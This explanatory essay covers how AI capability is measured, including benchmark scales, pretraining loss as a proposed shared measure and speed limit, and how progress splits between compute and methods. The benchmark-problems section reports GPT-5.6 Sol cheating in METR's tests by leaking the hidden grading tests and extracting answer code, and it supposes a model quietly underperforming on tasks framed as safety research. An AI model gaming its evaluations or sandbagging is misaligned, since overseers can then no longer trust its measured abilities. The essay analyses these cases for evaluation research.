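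Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that claiming AI is improving exponentially, or that a model was a big leap, requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, and Lewis argues that AI capability has none. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the formula Ho and colleagues assumed, and nobody has an independent way to check it.

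Some people think the logarithm of computing power is the natural scale, as in Altman's formula. A more detailed argument from 2026 uses effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, benchmark scores follow fairly symmetrical S-curves of similar width. On an ordinary scale, the curves are lopsided and their widths vary enormously. Many modern IQ tests use the same kind of S-curve for each question, which suggests that IQ also rises with the logarithm of effective compute, by perhaps 50 points for each tenfold increase. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take eighteen tenfold increases, far more than anyone can expect from better chips.

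This is a good reason to doubt claims about machines with an IQ in the thousands, but a weaker reason to believe that intelligence really is the logarithm. The argument uses this scale because the curves look tidy on it, and they look tidy partly because designers choose which tests to publish and how hard to make them. The number of points per tenfold increase is also a rough guess. At 100 points, the same gain would take nine tenfold increases, and at 25 it would take thirty-six. If a drug company needs one particular discovery, raising a model's chance of making it from 0% to 5% may be worth more than any later improvement, wherever that rise falls on the scale.

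Several conclusions hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order:

- The best models of late 2026 are more able than those of 2023.
- If a model beats human experts on a test, it beats them however anyone rescales the scores.
- Dates and delays stay the same. If one company reaches a rival's level seven months later, it is seven months behind on any of these scales.
- So does the computing power needed to reach a fixed level, which is why researchers use it to estimate the progress of methods.

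These data don't show that one model is twice as intelligent as another, or that intelligence is exploding or levelling off. The 7.6-fold difference in time horizon is real, but it describes the length of software tasks that models can complete.

Ho and colleagues found that growth in measured AI capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Doubling the length of the scale below the level reached then would make the growth look steady. But METR's time horizons also started growing faster at about that time, and nobody chose either scale to produce that result, so the change is probably more than an effect of the units. The statistical evidence is weaker, because when Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

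### Scores that are too high or too low

All of this assumes that the original scores are right. A model's training text may contain a test's questions and answers. If 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions have leaked, a model that can solve 60% of new ones will score 68%. The best protection is to keep the questions unpublished, or to write new ones and see whether the score falls. Mistakes in the answer key lower scores instead, because a model that solves everything correctly still can't reach 100%.

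Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark by training it on similar tasks, as may have happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests. Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers. If so, those models are further behind the leading closed ones than the index suggests. Companies may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and adds scores from independent leaderboards.

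The software around a model can change its score as much as a new model would, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Many of the scores Ho and colleagues collected came from outside sources that used different software for different models. A difference between two models' scores can therefore be partly due to the tools they used or how much reasoning they were allowed.

Safety filters can lower a model's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some requests that its filters flagged as risky, and evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model answered about 8% of the tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index. Neither method measures what Fable 5 could have done on those tasks, although both are fair ways to measure what a customer would get.

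Cheating is harder to correct for. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so it was not a straightforward measure of skill. Metavert reports that even among older results, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Estimates for the best models depend most on these tasks.

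A model may also perform below its ability without reporting it. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as ordinary engineering, but only 40% of equally hard tasks described as AI safety research. An evaluator who used only the second description would record 40% as the limit of the model's ability. Testing the model on matched tasks under several descriptions can expose such a gap, but only if the evaluator happens to vary the detail that causes it.

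## Using prediction error as a measure of intelligence

Many benchmarks saturate quickly, but there is always more text for a model to predict. Developers can therefore compare many generations of models by pretraining loss, their average error in predicting unseen text after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure, and published OpenAI's figures.

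### Probability, perplexity and compression

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. They repeat this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

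loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. If the model was certain of the right token, the penalty is 0. The penalty is 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of 50% and 4.61 if it gave 1%, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is about 3.2. A model that always gave equal probability to roughly three tokens, including the correct one, would have about the same perplexity. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity", because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

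Prediction is closely related to compression. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that the most compact code uses −log₂ p bits for an item with probability p. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender needs to transmit only what the model failed to predict. The four tokens above then take 6.6 bits, compared with 66 bits under a model that gives equal probability to each of 100,000 possible tokens. A model with half the loss can compress a text into half the space, not counting the model itself.

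### Why better prediction might mean more intelligence

A model can predict many tokens from grammar and common phrases alone, but others are much harder. A model that reliably predicts what follows "17 × 24 =" has to be able to multiply. Working out what a computer program is for helps a model predict the program's next line. Any skill that improves prediction lowers the loss, so nobody has to list these skills in advance. That is why Pachocki thinks progress in AI depends on training better compressors.

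AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gives some theoretical support to this view, because its preference for shorter programs is a form of compression. But AIXI also has to choose actions, and prediction loss does not measure how well a model does that.

Averaging also hides much of the ability that matters. Suppose one token in every thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%. This improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.0045, and another model could achieve the same reduction by predicting commas slightly better.

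*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures from Pachocki's post, and they cover a narrow range. The last column of the table converts each figure into the probability the model would have to assign to every correct token to get the same loss.

| Model or forecast | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
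| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.69 | 1.99 | 50% |

The equivalent probability rose by only ten percentage points from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, to the mathematics model, which can solve problems that mathematicians could not. It would have been very hard to guess this difference in ability from the loss alone. Kaplan's OpenAI counterpart expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but bases that forecast on a handful of earlier cases. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

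Kaplan is more positive about general forecasts and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company may therefore know roughly how good its next base model will be without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Pachocki also wants companies to use loss to decide when to slow down. They would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought this much better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on training compute doesn't account for better pretraining methods, but those methods would still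 lower the loss.

### The acceleration in 2026

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models' loss on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. METR fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

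The mathematics model's loss of 0.76 is 0.15 lower than GPT-4's 0.91. A fall of that size takes nearly seven years at the slower rate and a little under one year at the faster rate. If loss had kept falling at the slower rate after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have reached 0.76 around the start of 2030.

The slower rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So OpenAI had made rapid progress before, and the long pause may be the unusual period.

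gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and had plenty of unused computing power to apply them with. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

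If gw is right, neither of METR's rates is a good guide to the future. From GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, and progress might return to about that rate once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Loss would then fall from 0.76 in November 2026 to about 0.72 a year later. At METR's faster rate, it would fall to about 0.60. These predictions are far enough apart that another year of published figures should show which is closer.

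There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Every model is scored on the same set, so an unusually hard or easy one would not create a trend by itself, but the set could happen to contain the kind of code that newer models were trained on most. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He argues, among other criticisms, that newer models train with more focus on code, so their scores on code would improve faster than their general ability to predict text. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the things developers still adjust to improve pretraining, which gives Ord's argument some support.

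OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the average loss per token is 0.90, the total loss is 900. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 900 but the average rises to 0.947. That increase would cancel out about two years of progress at METR's slower rate. The change could therefore have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it happened in 2024 and cannot explain a sharp fall in 2026.

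### Ability that the loss misses

GPT-5.2 Pro scores 29 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though loss had barely changed. Most of the improvement came from post-training and from the computing power that models used before answering, as OpenAI learned to train models to reason. An assessor who tracked only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have wrongly concluded that progress at OpenAI had nearly stopped. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so loss does not capture that kind of improvement.

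Kaplan makes this objection with OpenAI's own losses and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

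Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A fall in loss is therefore more informative than a lack of change. A large fall gives developers a stronger base model to train further, but if loss stays the same, ability may have stopped rising or may be rising quickly for other reasons.

Pretraining still matters. In Raschka's description, it gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. OpenAI's reasoning models could improve without a lower pretraining loss because pretraining had already given them a great deal to work with. The figures do not show how much further post-training could have gone if pretraining had never improved again.

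Gains from post-training may also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on all its measures except WeirdML V2 once reasoning models arrived. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

Loss later began to fall faster, but the index has not yet sped up to match. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was still on the trend that began with the first reasoning models, even though loss had been falling seven times as fast since February. Gains from post-training may have slowed just as pretraining improved, or the benchmarks may be too easy to show the difference. The improvement may also be partly specific to code. A sevenfold acceleration in general ability would probably show in the index, though a modest one might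 not.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after its training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. A simple formula using the base models' loss and the release dates accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' index scores.

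At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so the gain at the same loss was 52% of that (interval 35% to 75%). If the same share applied to the leading closed models, a strict limit on loss would at most halve the speed of AI progress.

Ivanov doubts that the result would fully hold under a limit, because companies would put more effort into post-training and reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss. The estimate also leaves out the change from ordinary models to reasoning models, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. From GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI gained 15.5 points on Anthropic's index in seven months at almost the same loss, nearly four times as fast as Ivanov's estimate. Another such method could make the 52% figure far too low.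 But if developers tuned these open-weight models to benchmarks, part of the 6.9 points does not reflect real ability.

The study is also relevant to Ord's criticism of code as a test. Ivanov calculated loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, and the choice made little difference to the main result. Models that predicted one kind of text well usually predicted the others well too. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's chart reflects only better coding. However, scores on individual datasets agreed less closely, and OpenAI used only one small dataset.

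### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied a simplified case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. If it is right in a share a of cases and its confidence is c, then:

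loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Suppose model A is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence, and model B is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence. A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.70, so A scores better even though B gives more correct answers. B would have to be right about 89% of the time to match A's loss at 99% confidence. Someone who needs reliable probabilities might reasonably prefer A, but someone who only needs correct answers would choose B.

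Veličković and colleagues also studied Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved that if a common kind of Transformer can copy one endless string of 0s and 1s correctly and with high confidence, it will copy some other long strings wrongly while its loss stays very low. For example, it might copy 999 zeros followed by a 1 as 1,000 zeros. If it gave each correct zero a probability of 99.99% and the final 1 a probability of 0.01%, its average loss would be only about 0.009. Experiments with a small Transformer and with Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the expected pattern, although Gemma's results were noisier.

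These results are a good reason not to choose between two similar models on loss alone. They are a weaker objection to using loss to track progress over several years, because they give no evidence that the large fall in loss from GPT-4 to the latest models came only from better-judged confidence rather than better predictions. They also show why a low average loss cannot guarantee reliability on long tasks, where one wrong step may ruin the result.

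### Comparing companies and setting limits

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model to the latest internal ones. Loss falls over time, as it does at OpenAI. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If Anthropic's latest model had a lower loss than OpenAI's, that would not show that it was better at predicting text.

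Researchers can solve part of this problem by dividing the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) describes this measure, bits per byte, as a close relative of perplexity. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that comparison between companies can wait, because how loss changes across one company's models matters more at first.

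Companies could also manipulate the loss. To stay within a loss limit, a developer has to make its model look worse, which is much easier than making it look better to get a high benchmark score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any test containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would also work. If a developer made the model about 22,000 times less likely to predict a token that makes up 1% of the test text, the loss would rise by 0.10, enough to hide nearly eight months of progress at the 2026 rate. Kaplan notes that changes to the training setup could raise the loss without making a model any weaker, so a developer could evade a limit while giving up almost nothing.

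Kaplan also objects on safety grounds that if companies could not improve pretraining beyond a limit, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also find better training methods while they waited for the limit to rise, then advance quickly once it did.

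Pachocki's proposal already allows for some of this, since its limits would combine loss with other measurements. For these, Kaplan suggests a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work within the companies and check the figures. An auditor with access to a base model could look for a suppressed token or test the model on fresh text, neither of which can be done from a published curve alone.

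## Separating the gains from computing power and from better methods

When a measure of ability rises, the cause may be more computing power, better methods or both. Researchers can separate their effects with experiments that change one and keep the other fixed. Historical records seldom allow this separation, because programmers usually improved their methods while their machines were getting faster.

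### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields. For each one they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
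|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Chess ratings are usually given in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 242 points above should score about 80%.

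The main result is that in these fields, each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by the same number of points or degrees, whereas economists usually assume that a given percentage increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage. The average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At 0.33°F per tenfold increase, removing one more degree would take about a thousand times as much computing power. The weather service's computing power grew by 48% a year, and at that rate the increase would take almost 18 years. Improvement requires such large increases partly because doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation, and in chess the number of positions multiplies with every extra turn of search.

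The percentages in the table show how closely performance followed computing power, not how much of the improvement computing power caused. The computing power used by chess programs grew tenfold about every seven years. Suppose each tenfold increase by itself added 121 points, and programmers' new ideas added another 121 points over the same seven years. The fitted line would still show 242 points per tenfold increase, and computing power would seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

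A low percentage of explained variation can mislead too. In Go, computing power doubled every year, which at 246 points per tenfold increase comes to about 74 points a year. Go programs gained about 84 points a year on average, although that average covers a longer period. The line therefore accounts for most of the progress, even though it explains only 49% of the variation. Much of the remaining variation may come from differences between programs of the same age.

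Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics alone can't establish causes, so they rely on engineering tests. For example, weather forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not how much of fifty years of progress came from computing power and how much from better methods.

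Two of the five results are also fragile. The protein-folding line has only five points, because almost none of about 200 papers reported how much computing power the researchers had used. The oil analysis covers only BP and first removes a downward trend of 14 percentage points a year, to account for drilling getting harder as the easy wells run out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would raise the success rate by 228 points, which is impossible without a large offsetting decline. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the trend describes that decline.

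### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess offers a better comparison, because anyone can run a new program on an old machine. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level in 1997 with far more computing power. Old programs also play much better on modern hardware, so better methods and more computing power both contributed to progress.

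The comparison slightly overstates the gains from better methods. Programmers tune modern chess programs by having them play enormous numbers of test games on fast computers. A modern program running on a 1994 computer still benefits from that tuning, which nobody in 1994 had enough computing power to do.

When planning Deep Blue, its engineers estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew about 10⁸-fold, or eight tenfold steps, and ratings rose by roughly 2,300 points. At 200 points per step, hardware contributed 1,600 of those points, or about 70%.

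Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put hardware's share of the gains in chess lower. She estimated that chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for roughly half of this, though she called the estimates very noisy. Across the fields she studied, which also included Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and machine learning, gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total.

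Grace's cleanest data came from competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. The organisers ran every program on the same hardware, so any gain had to come from the software. Performance rose by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress, but Grace warns that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot. For example, some planning and scheduling programs roughly doubled in speed every year, but they were well known partly because they had improved so quickly.

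### Chess ratings and the singularity

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design ever more intelligent ones. He pointed out on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine many times more intelligent would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten showed that if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows over time T like T × log T. Between T = 100 and T = 200, it would increase 2.3 times, slightly more than the doubling a straight line would give.

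The argument's weakness is that it measures progress in Elo points, and the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 242 points means odds of about 4 to 1, and a lead of 484 points means odds of about 16 to 1. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, which is true for ranking players, but Grace argues that the output should probably be in the same units as the input when testing whether a process feeds on itself. For machine design, that would mean measuring how much more efficient the next machine becomes when the designer becomes ten times as efficient, which can't be determined from chess ratings. Felten's argument does show that an explosion isn't guaranteed, which was his main point.

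### Putting methods and chips in the same units

Researchers measure improvements in language model methods by how much computing power they save. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10²³. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, which is 5. Effective compute is the physical computing power multiplied by this gain. A company that trains a model on 10²⁴ operations with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴, because the old method would have needed that many operations for the same result.

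"Better methods" here means every source of gains except the number of operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than algorithms.

In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI studied hundreds of language models and estimated that pretraining efficiency had grown about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, nearly tripling each year. Physical computing power grew by a factor of about 10 million over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounted for about 62% of the growth in effective compute and better methods for 38%.

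For later models, Ho and colleagues used the ability scale that they had built from many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability is:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to computing power, and b is the quality of the method. To measure k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained the different-sized models in each family with the same recipe, so comparing them comes close to changing only the computing power. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the usual rate. By their conversion to METR's time horizon, the same increase lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. With GPT-4's methods, OpenAI would have needed about 500 times as much training compute to reach GPT-5's level.

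Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k and undoing the logarithm gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the computing power needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

This figure is very uncertain because k is uncertain. Estimates of k from the three Llama families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, and the yearly gain in efficiency could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. A small k produces a large estimate for methods because, if extra computing power helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the observed improvement.

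### A worked split

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for the training compute of notable models. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, then:

growth in effective compute = 4.1 × 6 ≈ 25 times a year

The two factors multiply, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense. Their logarithms add, which allows a split:

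share from computing power = ln 4.1 / ln 24.6 = 1.41 / 3.20 = 44%

Better methods supply the other 56%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of efficiency growth.

| Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Share from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 56% |
| 6 times | 25 times | 44% |
| 10 times | 41 times | 38% |
| 50 times | 205 times | 27% |

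All of these rates fall within the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible. An assessor can fairly conclude that both causes matter, but not which matters more. Replacing the 4.1-fold yearly growth in computing power with the fivefold growth for leading language models changes the middle row only from 44% to 47%, so nearly all the uncertainty is about methods.

### When a method works better on a bigger machine

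The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of computing power in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from.

They began with ablation experiments, replacing one component of a modern model with an older version and measuring how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the procedure for adjusting the weights and the method for tracking word order. Most changes saved less than half the computing power. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9 times, because some of their effects overlapped. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and models that use only some of their weights for each token brought the total to about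 76 times, leaving a gap of nearly 300-fold.

They then looked for methods whose benefit grows with scale. The first was the change from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes a longer run or a larger model. They extrapolated to about 10²² operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain.

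The second change was to how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules differ little for small models, but the difference grows with model size. At the 2023 scale, switching to the newer rule gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times as much computing power.

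Together these two changes give a gain of about 1,300 times, and the remaining innovations raise this by a factor of 2.6, to about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain. This total still differs from the original estimate by a factor of 6.5.

The 2023 figure comes from extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. At that distance, a small error in the slope of either line produces a large error in the result. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the study extrapolated to about 10²³ operations and estimated a gain of more than 20,000 times. The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence about how large that advantage was in 2023.

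If the result is roughly right, small developers gained far less from better methods than large ones did. At 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law alone would give.

### The rate depends on the old method

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same models can seem to improve quickly or not at all, depending on what they are compared with. In a hypothetical example, a company trains the same kind of model every year, with no new ideas but with 4.1 times as much computing power each time. The model is a Transformer that uses only some of its weights for each token. It is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so its efficiency grows by 0% a year by that comparison. Its advantage over an LSTM widens as the training runs get larger, so its efficiency grows by 63% a year when the LSTM is the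 baseline.

The worked split then gives a false answer. Measured against the LSTM, effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year (4.1 × 1.63), and the formula attributes 26% of that growth to better methods, even though nobody has invented anything. All the growth came from buying more computing power for a method that uses it well.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example that shows the problem from the other side. A new method saves almost nothing when researchers discover it, with a gain of 1.1. The company then makes its training runs 1,000 times larger, and at that scale the gain is 4. Effective compute has grown 4,000-fold. There are two ways to divide it:

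| Order of the changes | Gain from method | Gain from computing power | Method's share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method first, then more computing power | 1.1 times | 3,636 times | 1% |
| More computing power first, then new method | 4 times | 1,000 times | 17% |

Both rows are correct. The difference between them is the gain that required both more computing power and better methods. A single percentage for methods hides this shared gain, and the problem gets worse over longer periods because computing power grows more between the first and last measurements.

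Frequent measurement keeps the problem small. In another invented example, Davidson supposes that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain from better methods seems to be about 3.3 times. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the gain at the old scale is 2.5 times. Better methods account for 52% of the year's progress by the first calculation and 40% by the second. Davidson guesses that companies use the first, and that correcting it would change their figures only slightly.

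### Data and the machines' workload

Another experiment compared old and new methods at a fixed scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss on one text would have favoured models trained on similar text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

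Together they amount to a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimate of sixfold a year for leading models. Scale may explain some of the difference. The leading companies also keep their best methods and data secret, and the study covers only pretraining.

Work on model design still mattered, and Patel and Han argue that its main contribution was to make large training runs possible. On very large clusters, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and a method that prevents this may save nothing in a small run. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

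Some improvements in method look like growth in computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep chips busy as chips get faster and companies connect more of them. Suppose a company's cluster grows tenfold, and new software keeps its chips running at 40% of their top speed when they would otherwise have fallen to 20%. Half of the operations in the new training run depend on that software, but an outsider would record a tenfold rise in computing power and no progress in methods.

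### Post-training and time to think

Pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and o1 scores 2.28. At the average return to computing power (k), matching o1's score with GPT-4o's methods would have taken about 21 times as much training compute. The highest value of k gives 13 times, and the lowest gives 70. Epoch AI lists separate estimates of about 10 times for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, and 5 to 30 times for other individual post-training methods.

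Reasoning models' gains came partly from computing power, because these models use far more inference compute per answer than standard models do. Comparing only training compute therefore overstates the gain from better methods. To separate the two, an evaluator could limit a reasoning model and a standard model to the same number of operations per answer, then raise the limit in steps. If the reasoning model leads at every limit, its training helped. If it leads only at higher limits, its advantage also depends on inference compute.

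Small models that learn from large ones distort the split in a similar way. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took 3% as much computing power to train. This apparent gain of more than 30 times leaves out the computing power used to train the larger model. The method also doesn't directly produce abilities that the larger model lacks.

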